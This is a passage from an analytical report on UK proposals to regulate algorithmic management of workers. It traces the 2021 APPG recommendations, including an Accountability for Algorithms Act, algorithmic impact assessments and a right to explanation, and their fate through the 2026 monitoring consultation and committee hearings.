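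The draft also covers tools bought from outside suppliers, as Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026) notes. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In its October 2023 guidance on monitoring, the ICO told employers to inform workers what they monitor and why, choose the least intrusive means, and carry out an impact assessment where the risk to workers is high.

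### Whether enforcement would be enough

Some politicians and officials doubted that Britain needed new legislation. At an event in Parliament in June 2023, reported by the campaign group Connected by Data, the Conservative MP and former technology minister Damian Collins accepted that it might be necessary, but said the question was whether people could be "confident the protections that exist already can be applied", including employment law. A government-commissioned review of algorithmic bias had taken a similar position in 2020. Thomas, one of its advisers, complained in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* that it should have called for legislation instead of more guidance.

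McKinley's account of the Equality Act partly supports Collins, since Adam's company could not escape liability by blaming its supplier. So does the ICO's recent work on recruitment. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) describes evidence from more than 30 employers. Most told the ICO that they used automated tools only to support decisions, but many of the tools were making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Many employers did not realise this, and so had not put the required safeguards in place. They were not following the rules that already applied to them, and a further act would not by itself have changed that.

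The same findings make it harder to rely on workers to enforce their own rights. An applicant cannot ask for a human review of an automated rejection if the employer does not know the decision was automated. Stephanie Peacock, then a Labour frontbencher, said at the 2023 event that the existing framework could not give workers the protection they needed. Garfield Hylton, an Amazon worker from Coventry, said that companies like his employer had no reason to improve without legal force.

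The ICO has more power to act than it did in 2021. It has signalled that it may take enforcement action over recruitment, and since February 2026 it has been able to require reports and call people to interview. The employment law firm Littler notes that since 19 June workers have had a right to complain directly to their employer about breaches of data protection law. The firm also suggests that employers may wish to consider expanding automated decisions in human resources, now that the rules are looser.

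Better enforcement would help Adam most if the company had automated his dismissal or ignored his diabetes. It would help much less if he were a healthy, self-employed driver whose manager had properly considered the score. In that case, he could obtain his data and perhaps challenge the camera, but he would have no claim for unfair dismissal or disability discrimination, and no right to an easier target.

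## Third session: the proposed remedies and what became of them

On 13 July 2021 the group's last four witnesses discussed what to change. Goldstaub, who chaired the government's AI Council, said companies should be "required and encouraged" to remedy harm as early as possible, "not post event". Before switching on the app, Adam's employer would then have to think about drivers who need to stop and eat, instead of waiting for a driver to bring a claim.

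Imafidon wanted regulation to "consider the collective, as well as individual harm", which would cover cases like the 200 drivers who each lose £4 a week. Pakes asked who is responsible "at management and board levels" for the harm these systems do. He also wanted unions and employers to share in making the rules, which he said was much more common elsewhere in Europe. Leslie warned that algorithmic management threatens structures that have supported individual liberty for centuries. He also supplied a procedure for checking a system before anyone uses it, which is the most practical part of the inquiry's report.

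### The algorithmic impact assessment

The APPG on the Future of Work wanted organisations to assess any algorithmic system with significant effects on work or workers, such as one that decides who gets a job or on what terms. It credited the four steps of the assessment to Leslie's evidence and also cited a Turing Institute framework from the same year. Adam's company would have to:

1. Identify the people the system might affect, especially vulnerable groups, before buying or using it. The company would need to think of drivers with diabetes at this point, and to involve drivers in the rest of the assessment.
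2. Analyse the risks and how to prevent them. With the Good Work Charter as its checklist, the company would consider pay, dignity and autonomy as well as discrimination.
3. Act on the analysis and be open about its choices. It might, for example, leave medical breaks out of the score. The duty would extend along the supply chain, so the app's supplier would have to act too.
4. Keep assessing the system while it is in use. If drivers with health conditions still scored badly after six months, the company would have to change something else.

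This assessment would cover the whole job and always include equality, unlike the data protection assessment the company already had to carry out. The group also wanted to extend public bodies' equality duty to private firms, which would meet Mountfield's complaint about the Equality Act. The group was inconsistent about how much of the assessment Adam would see. Its list of recommendations gives workers a summary, but the fuller chapter gives them the full text.

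The proposed law would set the aim and basic requirements of an assessment, but leave how to meet them to later guidance. Each assessment would need "an element of independent evaluation", though the group did not say who would do this or who would pay. It also did not say how much harm a company could accept in return for lower costs. For example, if a new schedule cut delivery costs by 10% but left every driver more tired, the company might argue that a longer break was "appropriate action".

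The threshold is also slightly circular, because a company may not know that a system has significant effects until it has assessed the system. A statutory code could address this by listing uses that always meet the threshold, such as dismissal. Pakes got no real answer to his question about boards. The duty would fall on the organisation, and none of the recommendations makes a particular director responsible for it.

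### How much was new

The Act first appeared in *Mind the Gap*, a report from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), published in October 2020 by the task force Mountfield chaired. Gilbert and Thomas proposed it again in *The Amazonian Era*, published on 13 May 2021, five days before the first witness spoke. The table sets the group's five recommendations beside IFOW's earlier proposals, with the 2020 versions taken from the summary of *Mind the Gap*.

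| Recommendation, November 2021 | What it would do | What IFOW had already proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for Algorithms Act | Make public and private organisations carry out, disclose and act on algorithmic impact assessments | 2020: the same Act, centred on equality. May 2021: the same Act, covering adverse impacts |
| New rights for workers | Give workers rights to an explanation, to be involved, to flexible working, to disconnect after hours and to reasonable notice of shifts | 2020: rights to know and to be involved. May 2021: "Day 1" digital rights |
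| Partnership with unions | Let unions and charities use these rights on workers' behalf, make employers consult unions on high-risk AI, and fund the TUC to train workers | 2020: a group right to know. May 2021: collective bargaining over algorithms and repeal of "anti-union laws" |
| Stronger enforcement | Add the equality and employment regulators to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and let it certify systems or suspend their use | 2020: a new regulators' forum, with power to suspend algorithms. May 2021: a joint forum led by the ICO |
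| Human-centred AI | Build Good Work principles into the national AI strategy and have the Cabinet Office start a "Work 5.0" strategy on automation | May 2021: both ideas |

The hearings did change some of this. IFOW's 2020 version already required organisations to assess a system, adjust it and keep checking it, but Leslie's first step involved the people affected from the start. The group credited the TUC, whose AI project Towers led, with the idea of a right for unions to be consulted on high-risk AI. It also gave enforcement to an existing forum instead of proposing a new one, and it dropped the call to repeal anti-union laws, a call that Davis, as a Conservative, might have found hard to endorse.

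The rights to flexible working, disconnection and notice of shifts do not appear in IFOW's summaries of its earlier proposals. They are consistent with Gilbert's evidence about women cancelling care to take last-minute shifts, though the group also cited *The Amazonian Era* and the TUC's manifesto on that point. Like IFOW, the Work and Pensions Committee, a select committee, had recommended a Work 5.0 strategy.

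The central proposal was a plan IFOW had already written, and the witnesses mostly supported it. In its 2020 summary, IFOW called for an approach that was "principle-driven and human-centred" and covered the whole innovation cycle. Eight months later Imafidon, an IFOW trustee, told the group that "we need to be principle-driven; we need to be human centred", and to look across the entire life cycle. None of the printed quotations from the ten witnesses mentions the Accountability for Algorithms Act. Goldstaub's remarks carry the most weight because she advised the government and had no post at IFOW, but a minister could have agreed with all of them and strengthened data protection law instead of passing the Act.

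IFOW had proposed the Act a year earlier. That does not make it a worse idea, but because IFOW also took part in the inquiry, the group's report should not count as a second, independent case for the Act.

### Explanations and the developers' objection

The right to an explanation would let workers find out which systems their employer uses to monitor them, allocate work, set pay or discipline them, and what those systems measure. Employers would have to disclose this. The group modelled the right on a Californian bill that, according to the Institute for the Future of Work, would make warehouses reveal their quotas and metrics. Bloodworth could have used such a law to ask how his managers set his target.

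Developers feared that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets and help workers manipulate their scores. For example, if an app lowered a driver's score only for stops longer than five minutes, a driver who knew this could take three four-minute stops without losing points.

The APPG on the Future of Work responded by proposing layered explanations, an approach taken from the guidance Leslie had written for the ICO and the Turing Institute. Workers would get a clear account of the decision and how to challenge it, while regulators could ask for the more sensitive details.

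This is a good answer on trade secrets, because Adam does not need the source code to learn that his stops count against him. But the group also wanted workers to know the metrics, which are what they would game, so the answer is weaker on gaming. A better reply would have been that if drivers can raise their scores without doing the job any better, the company is measuring the wrong thing.

The group quoted a passage from the guidance about explaining decisions to customers, who can often go elsewhere if they dislike the answer. The group said it believed layers dealt with the developers' concerns, but no developer gave evidence on this.

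The right to be involved would go further than ordinary consultation, beginning when an employer first considered a system and covering its design as well as its use. The group cited the TUC's polling on how seldom employers consult, and IFOW's survey of USDAW members, 49% of whom thought more consultation would produce better systems. That is about half of a group that might be expected to favour consultation. The group proposed a right to "reasonable" involvement but did not say whether an employer could go ahead if workers objected.

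### Reception in 2021

The report came out on 11 November 2021, according to Make Difference's *APPG Calls For ‘Accountability for Algorithms Act’ For Workplaces*. Frances O'Grady, the TUC's general secretary, welcomed the rights to disconnect and to clear information about AI decisions. She also welcomed the proposal to fund the TUC's own technology taskforce, Computer Weekly reported. Pakes urged the government to listen to the report. Davis called the Act "urgently needed" in a tweet quoted in ITPro's *All-party group calls for better worker protections against AI*.

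The warmest responses came from one of the group's chairs and from two organisations that had given evidence, one of which stood to receive money. Neither news story quoted an employer, a software company or a minister. Lawyers were more detached. CMS thought some of the principles could apply across all sectors, while Whittaker expected any law to involve a "careful balancing act of many competing interests", including the government's wish to attract investment. Businesses may have stayed silent only because they did not feel threatened by a report that ministers could ignore.

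When the APPG on the Future of Work published its report, it hoped to influence a white paper on AI regulation that it expected in early 2022. It is unclear whether any minister responded to the group. Pakes made a similar argument to a select committee on business, telling MPs that firms had adopted AI too quickly for the good of their workers, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI adopted without due consideration for workers, MPs told*.

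Two years after the report, the APPG on the Future of Work was still asking whether the government should start a Work 5.0 strategy. It raised the question in its *APPG Speaker Briefing* (2023), written for a meeting after the government's AI Safety Summit. This time the trade body techUK sent its own speaker. The briefing also contains ten principles that IFOW had drafted with Labour's front bench as an amendment to the data bill that lapsed in 2024. One principle would have required employers to assess in advance how a system would affect individuals and groups, and to take reasonable steps in response, much as the 2021 report had proposed.

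### The 2026 consultation on monitoring

The government came closer to the group's ideas in July 2026, when ministers asked whether employers should have to consult staff about monitoring. *Workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade's consultation paper, traces the idea to the government's Plan to Make Work Pay and does not credit the 2021 inquiry. The plan says employers should consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. The paper offers three options.

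Option A is a statutory code of practice. If a worker won a claim under existing law, such as unfair dismissal, and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could raise the compensation by up to 25%. Breaking the code would not in itself give a worker a claim. The department admits that the code would not guarantee consultation and would do less for people who are not employees, because they can bring fewer kinds of claim.

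Option B is a new law that would make employers consult and negotiate before they bring in monitoring technology. They would have to try to reach agreement but could go ahead without it. Option C is guidance with no legal force, which the department concedes may do little to change the behaviour of employers who ignore good practice now. Ministers have also not ruled out doing nothing.

Only option B is close to the right to be involved, and it is more specific about who must talk to whom and which tribunal would enforce the duty. It also covers simple tools, such as a webcam that a manager watches, which might not count as algorithmic systems. It is narrower in other ways. The group wanted a right for all workers, whereas option B would work through representatives and fit employees most easily. If Adam were a courier on a delivery platform, he might get nothing from it. The group also wanted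 workers to have a say in how systems are designed, but design often takes place at a supplier, which option B would not cover.

None of the options would introduce algorithmic impact assessments, but the paper lists eight principles of good practice. Some of the examples resemble Leslie's steps: trying out a system with a group of workers first, checking whether its scores disadvantage disabled people, and reviewing it regularly. The code under option A would be based on these principles.

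The department recognises that consultation is also hard to time, because employers often introduce monitoring in stages. A firm might install cameras in March to investigate collisions and be using the footage in appraisals by September, and it is hard to say when it should have consulted. The four-step assessment suits this better because it continues for as long as the system is in use. The department asks whether significant changes should require further consultation, which would fix part of the problem. It also asks whether employers should need agreement before going ahead in some high-risk cases. That would give workers' representatives a veto, which the group never proposed.

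The consultation closed on 30 September 2026. The department promised a response but gave no date, and it is unclear whether one has appeared.

### The Business and Trade Committee

Nearly five years after the group's report, there was no Accountability for Algorithms Act. On the day the consultation opened, Anna Thomas of IFOW told a select committee inquiry into AI and the workforce that there were gaps between employment law and data law, and that Britain had still not passed substantive legislation in this area (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

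Thomas said the answer "may be a different overarching piece" of law, based on principles and forward-looking, with more information sharing and consultation at every stage from developer to workplace. She added that it would need time. She did not ask for the 2020 proposal by name, but her description fits it fairly well, in more tentative language.

Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC told the Business and Trade Committee that without a legal minimum, a logistics company that treats its workers decently will lose business to one that uses technology to squeeze them. The TUC has drafted its own model bill. He also cited a CWU survey in which 80% of workers said nobody had ever told them about AI being used in their workplace, although some of them may work where no AI is used.

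Martha Lane-Fox, who had just stepped down as president of the British Chambers of Commerce, spoke up for small firms before the committee, as no witness had in the 2021 inquiry. She wanted the government to make better use of existing rules before adding more, and imagined a small business owner pleading "don't make us do more stuff". But she agreed with Thomas and Cantwell-Corn that employers should at least be open about algorithms. If that view is common in business, the right to an explanation would meet less resistance than a duty to assess every significant system.

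Thomas also gave some evidence on how far employers go without a legal duty. IFOW and the CIPD had studied eight cases of responsible AI adoption across different types of firm and the public sector. They found some good practice, but no organisation that systematically involved staff at every level, from choosing tools to designing jobs and training. Ordinary employers probably do less, since these were cases of responsible adoption.

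The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said its members would write their report over the summer. It is unclear whether they have published it.
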